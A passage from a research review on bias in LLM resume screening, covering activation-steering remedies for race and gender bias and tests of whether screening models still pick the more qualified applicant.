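1. Run the model on a separate set of invented scenarios and average its activations for each group, for example Black and White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that distinguishes the groups.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and let b be the midpoint.
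4. While the model reads a resume, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, which moves it to the midpoint along u and leaves everything else alone.

For example, if the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3 along the direction, the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 2. The researchers made this edit for race and gender together.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous resumes, the models favoured Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over Georgetown and Emory. Removing names would not remove this gap, but the edit greatly reduced it, even though the researchers had derived the edit from different text.

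This is the strongest evidence here for a remedy that addresses more than the name, but it concerns directional bias. Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates between groups and did not report how many individual decisions still changed with the name after the edit. The edit acts only along the race and gender directions, so a reaction to a particular name that is unrelated to race or gender would probably remain. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually lack.

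The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest loss in the smallest model. The researchers did not test whether the edited models still identified the better applicants.

The more recent *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) provides little evidence about hiring. Its only test model was TabPFN v2, which makes predictions from tables of data and is not an LLM. The two tasks were estimating children's risk of urinary tract infection and predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

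Researchers calculated how the model's activations changed when a person's race changed, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations to counteract the effect. In one version, only race changed, as in a name swap. In the other, an LLM also changed any features it judged to be affected by race. This comes closer to Kusner and colleagues' Definition 5 but depends on the LLM's guesses about causes.

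The researchers tested the corrections from each version and each task on both tasks, for a total of eight combinations. The average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by 2 to 15 percentage points in seven of them. In the eighth, it rose by 17 points, even though the correction came from the task it was tested on. The correction that reduced the effect most also lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The LLM-based corrections reduced the effect less, but lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

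### Why every remedy needs a test of validity

A remedy could appear to succeed by making the model less responsive to everything, including qualifications. For example, an evaluator that gives everyone a 5 passes every name test, because its score ranges and flip rates are zero and its average scores are equal across groups. It also satisfies Definition 5, which, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, does not measure how good a predictor is. An employer therefore needs to check that the model still prefers better applicants after the change.

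To test this, Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions and had LLMs write a resume that met exactly the stated requirements for each job. They made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. In each pair, one resume had everything the other had and more, so the right choice was clear. The table shows how often some of the nine models chose correctly. Ranges cover resumes written by two LLMs.

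| Model | Resumes one qualification apart | Resumes three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which the test allowed, so the two Llama models are hard to compare on accuracy alone. On software engineering jobs, both chose correctly in a little over 70% of pairs, but the smaller model picked the worse resume in 14% of pairs and the larger model did so in 2%. An employer who needs a shortlist would need some way to decide the pairs where the model refused to choose.

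The researchers also used pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Llama 3.3 70B declined in 96% of the software engineering pairs, but it also declined in 26% of the pairs where one resume was clearly better. A high score on the equal pairs does not by itself show that a model is fair, because a model that always declined would score 100% on them and zero on the others.

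Accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment either. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger resume, but when the researchers forced it to choose between equally qualified people, it still selected candidates from some groups more often than others. GPT-5 showed almost no such differences.

These accuracy figures are probably higher than an employer would see. On anonymised real resumes from Reddit, the models were 9 percentage points less accurate on average. Real applicants are also rarely so easy to rank, since one may have more experience and another a better degree. Ul Haq and colleagues used a public dataset that labels each resume as suitable or unsuitable for a particular job. Given a randomly chosen suitable resume and a randomly chosen unsuitable one, GPT-6 Luna would score the suitable one higher only about 65% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol about 64%. Some of the labels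 may be wrong, but the results show that models that do well on carefully constructed pairs may not do well on ordinary ones.

An employer could combine the two kinds of test by scoring a stronger and a weaker version of each resume under several names, before and after applying a remedy. The employer could also use these scores to compare the effect of a name with the effect of a qualification. If losing a required qualification lowers the score by 0.5 points on average, a name effect of 0.05 is minor, but a name effect of 0.5 is as large as the effect of losing the qualification.
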